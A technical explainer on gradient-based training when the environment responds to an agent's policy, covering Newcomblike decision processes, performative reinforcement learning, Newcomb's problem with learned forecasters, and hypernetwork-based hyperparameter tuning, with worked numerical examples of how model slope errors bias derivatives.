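# Meta-gradients and bilevel objectives that pass through a learned model of a predictor

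## Policies, predictors and the derivative of reward

Meta-gradients and bilevel objectives that pass through a learned model of a predictor are methods for training a decision-making program when its surroundings react to how it decides. They belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that the surroundings react only to the agent's actions, as when a car brakes and the car behind it brakes too. But the drivers in a city may also have learned that one make of car always brakes, and may pull out in front of it for that reason. Their behaviour then depends on the car's general rule for how to act, and a training method that ignores this dependence can produce a rule that serves the car badly.

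Such a rule is called a policy. Its adjustable parameters, written θ, determine the probability that the agent takes each action in each situation. In a large system θ stands for the weights of a neural network; in a toy example it can be a single number. Write J(θ) for the average total reward that the policy earns. Gradient ascent raises J by repeatedly computing its derivative with respect to each parameter and moving each parameter slightly in the direction that increases J. Backpropagation is the usual way to compute derivatives in a neural network. The computer runs the calculation forwards, keeps the intermediate results, then works back from the output, applying the chain rule at each operation. This works for any chain of differentiable operations, but the computer must have the whole chain, so it cannot backpropagate through a crowd of drivers.

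### Environments that respond to the policy

The standard mathematical setting, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. Both functions depend on the state and the action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) adds the policy as an input to both. In the resulting Newcomblike decision process, the transition function is T(s, a, π) and the reward function is R(s, a, s′, π), where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and π the policy. Both functions are defined even for actions that π never takes, so one can ask what an always careful car would gain from a single aggressive turn. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which someone fills a box with money or leaves it empty according to a forecast of the player's choice.

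A predictor is anything in the environment that responds to the policy and not only to the action. It may be a forecaster, an opponent or a population of users, and it need not be sophisticated. Bell and colleagues contrast their model, the Newcomblike decision process, with Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower plays the best possible reply. Human drivers probably do not reason rationally about rare events such as crashes, and they work from a simplified picture of how an autonomous car behaves. A Newcomblike decision process can include such drivers without assuming that they respond optimally.

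The paper opens with an imagined experiment in which an autonomous car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, and nobody else on the road knows which. The careful style presumably does better, since the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But if thousands of these cars were on the road with the careful style built in, other drivers would learn what to expect, cut in and refuse to give way. Journeys would become much longer than in the experiment, and part of the safety benefit would be lost.

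Something like this does happen, though it is hard to tell how often. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* reports on one person's video, in which a Texas driver says she goes first at stop signs, even without right of way, because she knows a Waymo robotaxi will stop. Waymo has since made its cars more assertive, according to electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), but the reason it gave was that passive cars disrupt traffic, which is a slightly different problem. Bell and colleagues expect most real settings to be only partly Newcomblike, with most of the environment reacting only to actions.

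Performative reinforcement learning is a parallel line of research. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) likewise let the chosen policy change rewards and transitions. A typical example is a recommender system whose users adapt to it.

### The direct term and the response term

Let p(θ) be the predictor's response to the policy with parameters θ. The reward depends on θ twice over, once through what the agent does and once through how the predictor responds, so write it as J(θ) = F(θ, p(θ)). The chain rule then gives

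dJ/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂p) · (dp/dθ).

The left-hand side is the total derivative. The direct term, ∂F/∂θ, credits the agent for acting better while the predictor's response is held fixed. The response term, the product on the right, credits the agent for being the kind of agent that the predictor responds well to.

In an example with invented numbers, let θ be the fraction of days on which the car drives carefully, and p the share of other drivers who cut in. The car earns 10 − 8p on a careful day and 8 − 8p on an assertive day, so careful driving is better by 2 whatever the others do. The average is F(θ, p) = 8 + 2θ − 8p. Suppose the other drivers know θ but cannot tell whether the car is driving carefully on a given day, and respond with p(θ) = θ²/2. The direct term is 2 everywhere and the response term is −8θ. The total derivative is therefore 2 − 8θ, which reaches zero at θ = 1/4, where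 the car earns 8.25. A car that follows only the direct term ends at θ = 1, where it earns 6, less than the 8 it would have earned by never driving carefully.

The same decomposition appears wherever one party adapts to another. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) applies it to a leader whose adversary plays a best response. The leader follows the total derivative of its objective, whereas ordinary training would use the partial derivative.

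### Why standard methods leave the response term out

Policy-gradient methods estimate the derivative of J from recorded experience. The probability of a sequence of events is the product of the probability of the first state and, at each step, the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. In a Markov decision process, only the policy's terms contain θ, so the rest drop out on differentiation, as *Policy Gradient with Second Order Momentum* (2025) shows line by line. The derivative of J is then an average of the derivatives of log π(a | s), each weighted by how well things went after the action. Because the transition probabilities do not appear in this formula, anyone with sample trajectories can estimate the gradient without knowing how the environment works, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning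 For Economics* (2026) points out.

In a Newcomblike process, those discarded terms do contain θ. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) derived the full expression in *Performative Policy Gradient*. It is the classical policy gradient plus one term for how the transition probabilities shift with the policy and another for how the rewards shift. The classical part is the direct term, and the other two make up the response term. The response term is the hard part to estimate, because data from a single policy reflect the environment's response to that policy but not how the response would differ under another. In the car example, the ordinary policy gradient is exactly 2 for every θ.

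Q-learning leads to a similar result by a different method. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the entry for that state and action part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It mostly picks the action with the highest entry for its current state. The table has one entry for each state-action pair and nowhere to record that a different policy would have changed all the entries at once.

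### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues use a notion from philosophical decision theory to describe the policies to which such an agent can converge. A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent is following that policy. Their theorem concerns value-based agents, which choose actions by learned values, as in Q-learning. If such an agent converges to a policy, that policy is ratifiable in every state the agent visits infinitely often, provided that two conditions hold. In the long run, the agent must almost always choose an action whose estimated value is at or near the highest. And if its policy converges, its estimates must converge to the true values under that policy. Q-learning and two related update rules satisfy the second condition when the agent uses a lookup table, tries every action in every state infinitely often and has suitable learning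 rates, provided that the environment responds continuously to the policy.

The proof is by contradiction. If the policy settled while still giving non-negligible probability to an inferior action, the value estimates would come to reflect the difference, and the agent, which chooses by those estimates, would move away from that action. If an action it had abandoned were better, exploration would reveal this and the agent would move toward it. Without endless exploration, this second step fails, and the argument shows only that all the actions the policy does take must be equally good under it.

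In the car example, the only ratifiable policy is θ = 1. The optimal policy is θ = 1/4, but a careful day still beats an assertive one by 2 there, so a value-based agent that started at the optimum would drive carefully more often and move away from it.

Ratifiable policies can be good ones. In Death in Damascus, another puzzle, a traveller must choose between two cities and dies if Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, has gone to the same one. Tossing a fair coin is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. The theorem also doesn't guarantee convergence. Every Newcomblike process with a continuous response has at least one ratifiable policy, but an agent that always gives most of its probability to one action can't settle on a fair coin toss. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which even agents that mix their actions smoothly are driven away from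 the only ratifiable policy.

They left policy-gradient methods to later work, but the arithmetic carries over when there is one state and two actions. If θ is the probability of one action, the direct term is the difference between the two actions' values under the current policy. Ascent on the direct term can therefore stop only where the actions are equally good or where the better one has probability 1, and both kinds of policy are ratifiable.

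In performative reinforcement learning, a performatively stable policy is the best policy for the environment that it brings about. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, stress that such a policy can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount that further retraining does not remove. In simulations by Basu and colleagues, a method that includes the response term reached an average return of about 18, while one that seeks stability stayed near 0. The simulations used a small gridworld, the field's only benchmark at the time, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other problems.

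### Loops inside loops

Sometimes the predictor is also learning, and sometimes a second process tunes the agent's learning from outside. An inner loop is a learning process, such as an agent practising a video game. An outer loop adjusts the inner loop based on its results. For example, a program might read the agent's final score, change the learning rate and start the practice again.

A meta-gradient is the derivative of the outer objective taken through one or more inner learning steps. Suppose one inner step moves a weight from 0 to w = 2η, where η is the learning rate, and the outer objective is −(w − 1)². At η = 0.2, w is 0.4 and the derivative of the outer objective with respect to η is −2(0.4 − 1) × 2 = 2.4, so the outer loop should raise η. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) applies this method to the discount factor, which sets how much later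 rewards count. The agent updates itself on one batch of experience, measures the updated policy on a fresh batch, and applies the chain rule back through the update to compute how the discount factor should change. The paper tests the method on 57 Atari games.

A bilevel problem is an optimization problem whose objective depends on the solution of another optimization problem. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of tuning a model's settings. The inner problem is to fit the model's weights to training data under a given penalty on large weights. The outer problem is to choose the penalty so that the fitted weights do well on separate validation data. The derivative of the outer objective has the form already seen, a direct term plus a term for how the inner solution changes, and *Natural Hypergradient Descent* (2026) writes it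 this way. If the predictor is an optimizer, its response p(θ) is the solution of an inner problem, so the agent faces a bilevel problem. When the response term is computed by differentiating through a few of the predictor's learning steps, it is a meta-gradient.

A single line of code can remove the response term by applying a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when differentiating. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) explains that a stop-gradient leaves the forward calculation unchanged and returns a derivative of zero in the backward pass. Applying one to p(θ) therefore leaves the computed reward the same but reduces its derivative to the direct term. Programmers often use stop-gradients deliberately. For example, Xu and colleagues follow the common practice of treating the target of a value estimate as constant when they update the estimate.

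### Handling the response term

The simplest option is to drop the response term. This is correct if there is no predictor, and harmless if the response is weak or the ratifiable policy is good.

One can also estimate the derivative by collecting pairs of policies and responses, fitting a differentiable model p̂(θ) to them, and backpropagating through the model in place of the world. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2024) does this for people who change their features to suit a published decision rule, such as applicants who study harder for the test that a college favours. A classifier learns to predict which features people will report given the decisions that the rule would make about them, and the method uses the classifier's derivative in place of the derivative of people's actual responses.

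One can also run each policy until the predictor has responded to it and keep the one that earned the most reward, which avoids differentiating through the response. Population-based training, which copies and mutates the better members of a group of agents, works roughly this way. Chen and Huang approximate the total derivative from differences between the returns of slightly altered policies, without a model of the predictor. However, each policy needs a new trial, and trials on real drivers or real applicants are slow.

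The first question for any of these methods is how errors in the learned predictor bias the derivative. Level error is the difference between the model's output at a policy and the true response there. Slope error is the difference between the rates at which the two change with the policy. Fitting a model to observed responses reduces level error but may not reduce slope error. In the car example, if the true response has an added ripple of 0.01 · sin(100θ) and the model matches everything except the ripple, the level error never exceeds one percentage point, but the slope error reaches 1. Each unit of slope error changes the estimated derivative of reward by 8, so the estimate can be wrong by 8 when the true derivative lies between −6 and 2.

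The other question is whether the outer loop, if there is one, ends up doing policy-level selection instead of improving single actions. Policy-level selection keeps or changes a whole policy according to its results in an environment that responds to the policy. Such a loop can reward a policy for the response it draws, even if every gradient computation inside the loop applies a stop-gradient to the predictor.

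## Newcomb's problem with a learned predictor

Newcomb's problem is small enough to work through by hand, and it contains most of the difficulties with learned predictors. A player faces a transparent box that holds a small sum and an opaque box that holds either a large sum or nothing. The player takes either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor, here called the forecaster, has filled the opaque box only if it expected one-boxing. The payoffs below come from Bell and colleagues, who put 5 in the transparent box and 10 in a full opaque box. The analysis of a learned forecaster is this report's own.

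### The slope that makes one-boxing pay

Let q be the probability that the agent one-boxes and p the probability that the forecaster fills the opaque box. One-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5, so the agent's average reward is

F(q, p) = 10p + 5(1 − q).

With p held fixed, moving q from 0 to 1 lowers the payoff by 5, so the direct term is −5 for every policy and forecast. The response term is 10 · dp/dq. A perfect forecaster predicts the policy exactly, so p = q, dp/dq = 1, and the total derivative is −5 + 10 = +5. Gradient ascent using the total derivative leads to q = 1, where the agent earns 10, while ascent using only the direct term leads to q = 0, the only ratifiable policy, where it earns 5.

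An ordinary policy-gradient method finds only the −5. It weights each return by the derivative of the log of the sampled action's probability, which is 1/q for one-boxing and −1/(1 − q) for two-boxing. The average is therefore 10p − (10p + 5) = −5. The forecast cancels because the money in the opaque box is the same whichever action the agent samples.

If a model fitted to data replaces the forecaster, and its output has slope s with respect to q, the estimated derivative is −5 + 10s, which has the right sign only if s > 1/2. A model with s = 0.4 gives −1 and leads the agent to two-box. A model with s = 0.6 gives +1, which is a fifth of the true value but still leads the agent to q = 1. A world model that takes states and actions as inputs, but not the policy, has s = 0.

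The threshold depends on the amounts in the boxes. If the transparent box holds A and a full opaque box holds B, the estimated derivative is −A + Bs, which is positive only when s exceeds A/B. In the classic version, A is $1,000 and B is $1,000,000, so the slope only has to exceed 0.001. A model could miss 99.8% of a perfect forecaster's slope and still give a positive derivative. The amounts are closer together in Bell and colleagues' version, which makes it a much harder test for a learned predictor.

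What the forecaster predicts also matters. In most versions of the problem, it predicts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the player cannot randomise unpredictably. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary Markov decision process. If the forecaster is right about the action with probability α, one-boxing earns 10α and two-boxing earns 5 + 10(1 − α). The difference, 20α − 15, is entirely in the direct term, so an ordinary policy gradient captures it.

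Suppose the forecaster instead reads the policy, with p = (2α − 1)q + 1 − α. Every policy earns the same as before, so the total derivative is still 20α − 15. But it now consists of a direct term, −5, and a response term, 10(2α − 1), which the agent can't learn from its sampled actions. Bell and colleagues consider this version more realistic for AI. A program can act pseudo-randomly, but anyone with its source code may be able to work out its action probabilities.

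### How model errors reach the derivative

Return to the general reward J(θ) = F(θ, p(θ)), and write F_θ and F_p for its partial derivatives. An agent that relies on the model throughout uses p̂ in three places: to evaluate F_θ, to evaluate F_p and to supply the slope. Subtracting the true derivative from the estimate gives

bias = [F_θ(θ, p̂) − F_θ(θ, p)] + F_p(θ, p) · (p̂′ − p′) + [F_p(θ, p̂) − F_p(θ, p)] · p̂′.

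The first bracket is level error in the direct term, because the agent evaluates its actions against the wrong response. The middle product is the slope error multiplied by how strongly reward depends on the response. The last product comes from level error inside F_p.

In the Newcomb game, F_q is −5 and F_p is 10 whatever the forecast, so both brackets are zero and the bias is ten times the slope error. If the true forecaster follows p = 0.8q and the model is p̂ = 0.8q + 0.2, the model's forecast is wrong by 0.2 everywhere, but the total derivative computed through it is still the correct +3.

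Level error begins to matter when the forecast changes how much better one action is than another. Suppose that the forecaster puts 15 in the transparent box instead of 5 whenever it fills the opaque box. Then F = 10p + (1 − q)(5 + 10p). Against a perfect forecaster, the total derivative is 15 − 20q, and the best policy is q = 0.75, which earns 10.625. If a model has the right slope but overestimates p by 0.1, the derivative becomes 14 − 20q, and gradient ascent stops at q = 0.7, where the agent earns 10.6. This level error lowers the agent's payoff by 0.025, whereas a slope error that flips the sign in the original game lowers it by 5.

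The last product is still zero in this altered game because average reward is always linear in the probability of a yes-or-no forecast. It becomes nonzero when reward is nonlinear in the response, for example when delays grow faster than traffic.

A bound follows if these quantities vary smoothly. Suppose that F_θ changes by at most L₁ per unit of p, that F_p changes by at most L₂ per unit of p, and that F_p and p′ never exceed M and S in size. If e is the size of the level error and d the size of the slope error, then p̂′ is at most S + d in size, and

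|bias| ≤ (L₁ + L₂S)e + Md + L₂ed.

In *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator*, Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for engineering problems in which a neural network replaces a slow physical simulation. Wherever the network's version of the objective is flat, the true derivative is at most some factor times e + d + ed. If the true objective is strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), a similar bound limits the distance between a nearby flat point and the true minimum. Their remedy is to train the network on the simulator's derivatives as well as its outputs, which is possible because a physics solver can supply those derivatives, often with little computation, whereas a crowd of drivers can't.

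Much of the bias disappears if the agent acts in the real environment and takes only the slope from the model. The rewards then reflect the true response, so the agent can estimate F_θ(θ, p) from sampled actions without a model. If it also observes the response and knows how reward depends on it, it can evaluate F_p at the true p. Both bracketed terms are then zero, and the remaining error is the slope error times F_p, plus sampling noise. *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (2025) describes methods of this kind, which use a learned model only in the backward pass and so depend on the accuracy of its gradient. Taking only the slope from the model would bring the agent back from q = 0.7 to q = 0.75 in the altered game, but would change nothing in the original game, where the slope error was the whole bias.

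The slope error is easier to control when the predictor optimises an objective that the agent knows, because the agent can then derive the slope from the optimality conditions and has to approximate only the response. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) proves that, under smoothness and convexity conditions, the bias is then at most a constant times the level error. The constant is larger when the predictor's objective is less sharply curved. For instance, a forecaster that minimises (p − q)² must satisfy p − q = 0, and differentiating this equation gives a slope of 1 however badly the agent estimates p. A model fitted only to observed forecasts has no such equation linking its slope to its level.

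### Accurate forecasts with the wrong slope

A ripple like the one in the car example can stop the agent from learning to one-box. Suppose the agent models a perfect forecaster as p̂ = q + 0.01 sin(200q). This model's predictions are again off by at most one percentage point, but its slope ranges from −1 to 3, so the estimated derivative ranges from −15 to +25 and has the wrong sign for about 42% of policies.

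Gradient ascent with small steps stops wherever the estimated gradient changes from positive to negative, which happens about every 0.03 in q. An agent that starts at q = 0 stalls at about 0.009, and one that starts at q = 0.5 stalls at about 0.512, where it earns 7.56 out of a possible 10. An agent reaches q = 1 only if it starts above 0.996.

A closer fit does not necessarily make gradient descent work better. Yao and colleagues give the example of approximating x² with x² + sin(kπx)/k. As k grows, the sine term shrinks toward zero, but its slope still reaches π. However large k becomes, the approximation has many local minima where descent can stop, some far from the true minimum at zero.

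Limiting the curvature of the level error helps to limit the slope error. Suppose the level error never exceeds ε and its second derivative never exceeds K, both in magnitude. Over a step of length h, the level error can change by at most 2ε, and curvature can offset at most Kh²/2 of the change that the initial slope would produce. The slope error is therefore at most 2ε/h + Kh/2, and the best choice of h makes this 2√(εK). With ε = 0.01 and a perfect forecaster, the estimated derivative keeps the right sign as long as K is below 6.25, but the ripple has a K of 400.

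The agent can also measure the model's slope over a distance instead of at a point, using [p̂(q + δ) − p̂(q − δ)] / 2δ. Level error can shift this quotient by at most ε/δ, which is 0.2 when δ = 0.05. With the rippled model, this method gives an estimated derivative between 3.9 and 6.1 for any q at least 0.05 from the ends of the range, while backpropagation gives values from −15 to +25.

Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, tested learned gradients on ordinary optimisation problems, with no predictor involved. Their baseline solver, which estimates gradients by making small changes to the inputs, solved 67 of 117 benchmark problems to high accuracy. When a neural network's gradient replaced that estimate, the solver solved 65. When the network only suggested points, and the solver kept a suggestion only if it sufficiently improved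 the true objective, the solver solved 84.

The network's training data also made a large difference. The solver accepted 70% of suggestions from a network trained on both values and estimated gradients, but only 15% when Bian and Xie removed the gradients from the training loss. They attribute this to the fact that a network fitted only to values can have curvature that the true function lacks. The network helped only solvers that had room to improve. A stronger solver solved 88 problems alone and 86 with the same network.

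In the Newcomb game, the agent can check a suggested step by playing the new policy until the forecaster has responded, then comparing its reward with the old policy's. This check is a small amount of policy-level selection. It would protect the agent from steps in the wrong direction, but it would not help an agent that had stalled at q = 0.512, because the estimated derivative there is zero and gradient ascent produces no step to check.

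### Where slope errors come from

An agent that has always played q = 0.3 against a perfect forecaster has found the opaque box full 30% of the time. The models p̂ = 0.3, p̂ = q and p̂ = 0.6 − q all fit this record exactly, but they give estimated derivatives of −5, +5 and −15. More rounds at q = 0.3 will give a more precise estimate of how often the box is full at that q, but no information about how that frequency changes with q.

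The same problem can be present even when the data look varied. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) discusses a lender whose model predicts each applicant's risk of default. The prediction affects the interest rate, which affects whether the applicant defaults. In the terms used here, the lender's model is the policy and the applicants are the predictor. An analyst could record the features, prediction and outcome for each applicant, then fit a second model that estimates the outcome from the features and the prediction.

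Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that this cannot, in general, identify the effect of predictions if the lender's model is deterministic, because each set of features appears with only one prediction. A model that ignores the prediction and uses only the features can fit the data as well as the true response does. Its slope with respect to the prediction is zero, so an optimiser that used it would lose the response term, and the error would not show up in the fit.

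Random variation in the predictions solves the problem by letting the analyst identify the response to any prediction that had a positive probability given the features. If the variation is small, the analyst can do this only for lending models close to the old one. However, lenders have reasons not to randomize predictions, since they would have to assign interest rates partly at random, which regulations make difficult.

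Two other conditions suffice without randomisation, but both assume that features and predictions have separate, additive effects on outcomes. The first is that the lender's model is more complex than the direct effect of the features. For example, if that effect is linear and the predictions contain a squared term, any squared term in the outcomes must come from the predictions. The second is that predictions take discrete values while the direct effect is smooth, so a jump in outcomes where the prediction changes must be due to the prediction.

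Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions by simulating responses on census data. Adding the prediction as an input made the fitted model worse at forecasting outcomes under a new lending model when none of the conditions held, but not when at least one did. They still recommend using such fitted models only for small updates to the deployed model. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, treats identification as an important practical obstacle to learning from observational data. It also describes a less demanding goal that Kim and Perdomo studied, which is to fit a model well enough for one specified purpose without recovering the full causal effect.

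The agent in Newcomb's problem already randomises its actions at q = 0.3, but it also has to vary q itself and let the forecaster respond to each value. *Bi-ZOL* (2026) presents a method for doing this with many parameters. The method shifts the parameters a distance δ forwards and backwards along a random direction, observes the two responses, and estimates the slope from their difference. It then multiplies this estimate by F_p and adds the direct term, with F_p and the direct term both evaluated at the actual response. On average, the estimate equals the slope of a smoothed response, which may differ from the slope at the current policy.

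Even so, estimating a slope accurately takes many rounds. Suppose the agent plays 100 rounds at q = 0.45 and 100 at q = 0.55 against a perfect forecaster, and observes whether the opaque box was full in each round. Each frequency has a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough for a reasonable estimate of the level. But the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.7, so it will fall below the threshold of 1/2 roughly one time in four. With 1,000 rounds at each policy, it will do so about one time in 80.

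Errors of this kind average out over repeated experiments. Noise in the measured policy does not. Epidemiologists know the effect as regression dilution, and Morgan, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Reflection on modern methods*, give the formula for a straight-line fit. In the Newcomb game it becomes

fitted slope = true slope × var(q) / (var(q) + var(noise)).

Random error in the measured policies spreads them along the horizontal axis without changing the forecasts, which flattens the fitted line. If the forecaster is perfect, the slope drops below 1/2 and the derivative changes sign once the noise variance exceeds the variance of the policies themselves. With the classic stakes, the sign changes only once the noise variance exceeds 999 times the policy variance.

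An analyst with only a log of past choices could easily cross the first of these thresholds. Suppose an agent's policies vary around q = 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the analyst estimates each policy from 20 choices. The policies have variance 0.01 and the sampling noise has variance 0.012, so the fitted slope is about 0.45 and the estimated derivative is about −0.5. With 100 choices per policy, the slope is about 0.81 and the derivative is about +3.1. Noise in the forecasts would make the fitted slope less certain but not bias it.

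The best solution is to record the agent's actual probabilities, which a program can usually report exactly. If that isn't possible, the analyst can measure some policies twice, estimate the noise variance from the disagreement and scale the fitted slope back up. Morgan and colleagues calculate that when the slope needs doubling, as it does at the point where the sign flips, it takes 216 repeats to estimate the correction to within about 20%. They also warn that the simple formula covers only one noisy input. With several, noise can increase some of the fitted slopes, so the response term for an agent with many parameters isn't necessarily too small.

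Misspecification is another source of slope error, and more data won't remove it. Suppose the forecaster fills the box with probability q², and the agent fits a straight line to policies spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line has a slope of 1, so the estimated derivative is +5 everywhere. The true derivative is −5 + 20q, which is negative below q = 1/4. The error happens to help an agent that starts at q = 0.1. Following the true derivative would take it to q = 0, where it earns 5, while following the fitted line takes it to q = 1, where it earns 10. Even an unbiased derivative gives only the local direction of improvement, and here the payoff falls until q = 1/4 before rising to its maximum at q = 1.

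### Comparing policies without a derivative

An agent that can estimate the reward of each policy as a whole doesn't need a gradient. Bell and colleagues note that most earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems studied learners that assign values to policies, and usually showed that these learners settle on the policy with the highest expected reward among those they consider. The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) choose in a similar way, but they calculate the values from a model of the environment.

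Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents whose models may not contain the true environment. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses unweighted and choose the policy whose lowest expected reward across them is highest. The hypotheses can depend on the policy, so the theory can model forecasters. *FUNDAMENTALS OF INFRA-BAYESIANISM* applies it to repeated versions of Newcomb's problem, including one with a noisy forecaster and one with two transparent boxes.

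Aryal and colleagues' agent works on problems with one state and finitely many outcomes. It keeps a list of candidate policies spaced across the policy space. In each round, it calculates every candidate's worst-case value and picks the policy with the highest. It then samples an action from that policy and updates its hypotheses on what it observes. The simulated environment receives both the action and the policy.

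In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and a full opaque box holds $10. The forecaster has accuracy α between 0.5 and 1, and predicts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)q + 1 − α, where q is the agent's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing is best when the response slope, 2α − 1, exceeds the threshold of 0.1 for these stakes, which happens when α exceeds 0.55. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy above and below this value. They report that it also behaves optimally in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, including cases where the best policy is random.

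These results show that the agent plans correctly when the forecaster is known. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full payoff table and the forecaster's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. With only one hypothesis to consider, the worst-case rule reduces to ordinary expected reward.

The approach should still tolerate level error better than backpropagation does. The earlier rippled model's reward estimates are off by at most 0.1, so the candidate with the highest estimate earns at most 0.2 less than the best candidate. If the agent compares candidates spaced 0.01 apart, it picks q = 0.98 and earns 9.9, whereas gradient ascent through the same model, starting at q = 0.5, earned 7.56. The drawback is that the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten settings for each of 20 parameters make 10²⁰ policies, and a neural network has far more than 20 parameters.

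The worst-case rule would apply if the agent knew only that α lay between 0.5 and 1. One-boxing guarantees an average of $5, which is its payoff when the forecaster guesses at random. Two-boxing guarantees only $1, since a perfect forecaster would leave the opaque box empty. Tossing a fair coin guarantees an average of $5.50, because the forecaster then fills the box half the time whatever its accuracy. The infra-Bayesian choice is therefore the coin toss. The agent would one-box only if it could rule out every accuracy below 0.55, where the slope is too small to make the total derivative positive.

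Aryal and colleagues did test the rule on a learning problem, but one without a forecaster. The agent chose between two options, and in risky worlds the option that gave a reward more often could also lose the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that started out believing only 1% were risky suffered this loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the correct starting belief. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution reduced its reward. Its median regret, the reward it lost compared with the best policy, was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct belief.

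## Tuning hyperparameters through a learned response function

The models in the Newcomb game were deliberately built with slope errors. Researchers who tune neural networks have found slope errors in working systems, and on small problems they can calculate the true slope for comparison. In their work, the learned model describes how a network's trained weights respond to its hyperparameters, which are settings that ordinary training doesn't change, such as the size of the penalty on large weights (weight decay) or the share of units that training switches off at random (dropout). There is no agent or forecaster, but the same mathematics applies because the trained weights depend on the hyperparameters much as a predictor's response depends on a policy.

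### The exact slope and its cost

Write λ for the hyperparameters, w for the weights, L_T(λ, w) for the loss on training data and L_V(λ, w) for the loss on validation data. Tuning is then a bilevel problem. The inner solution is the best response r(λ), the weights that minimise L_T for a given λ, and the outer objective is L_V(λ, r(λ)). Its derivative has the usual direct and response terms:

dL_V/dλ = ∂L_V/∂λ + (∂r/∂λ)ᵀ · ∂L_V/∂w.

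The direct term is usually zero because penalties and dropout apply only during training. The gradient then reaches the hyperparameters only through the response Jacobian ∂r/∂λ, which contains one slope for each pair of weight and hyperparameter. A stop-gradient on the weights would therefore make the gradient zero.

The implicit function theorem gives the table exactly. At the best response, the training gradient ∂L_T/∂w is zero. This stays true as λ changes and the weights follow, so the derivative of the training gradient with respect to λ must be zero as well:

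∂²L_T/∂w∂λ + (∂²L_T/∂w²)(∂r/∂λ) = 0, and so ∂r/∂λ = −(∂²L_T/∂w²)⁻¹ · ∂²L_T/∂w∂λ.

The theorem requires L_T to be twice continuously differentiable and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives in w, to be positive definite, meaning that L_T curves upwards in every direction. For a single weight with L_T = ½(w − 1)² + ½λw², the Hessian is 1 + λ and the mixed derivative in w and λ is w. At λ = 1, the best weight is 0.5 and its slope with respect to λ is −0.5/2 = −0.25.

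A network with m weights has a Hessian with m² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of m³ operations (*Bi-Level Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, 2025). For a million weights, that is 10¹⁸ operations at every outer step. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) describe common shortcuts in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*. One keeps the first few terms of a series for the inverse, which is inaccurate when the curvature differs widely between directions. Another replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which in the one-weight example would give a slope of −0.5, twice the true value. Another option is to differentiate through the training steps, but this takes a lot of memory, and stopping after a few steps biases the result.

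### Learning the response with a hypernetwork

The alternative is to learn the response function r(λ) with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (Lorraine, 2024) describes an early version by Lorraine and Duvenaud from 2017, which took hyperparameters as input and output weights optimised for them. Covering every possible hyperparameter setting would require a very flexible hypernetwork, so they also tried fitting one only near the current setting. *Self-Tuning Networks* (MacKay, Vicol and colleagues, 2019) made this local version practical for larger networks.

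Each layer of a self-tuning network (STN) has two weight matrices of the same size. The layer's weights are the first matrix plus the second, with each row of the second multiplied by a number that depends linearly on the hyperparameters λ. A layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 15 hyperparameters needs about 2 million parameters, compared with 16 million if every weight had a separate slope for each hyperparameter. MacKay and colleagues justify the saving by proving that a two-layer linear network with one particular penalty has a best response of nearly this form.

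Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the program adds a small random perturbation ε to the hyperparameters λ, and the hypernetwork r̂ outputs weights for λ + ε. The program computes the training loss of those weights, L_T(λ + ε, r̂(λ + ε)), and updates the hypernetwork to reduce it. Over many perturbations, this minimises the average of that loss over ε. In the second stage, the program holds the hypernetwork fixed, backpropagates the validation loss through it to λ, and updates λ to reduce that loss. It then returns to the first stage with the new λ, so the whole search fits into one training run.

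The hypernetwork learns by directly lowering the training loss of the weights it outputs. This avoids having to train a network to completion at each hyperparameter setting to collect pairs of hyperparameters and finished weights. The method works because the programmer knows the inner objective, whereas nobody knows the objective behind the behavior of a crowd of drivers.

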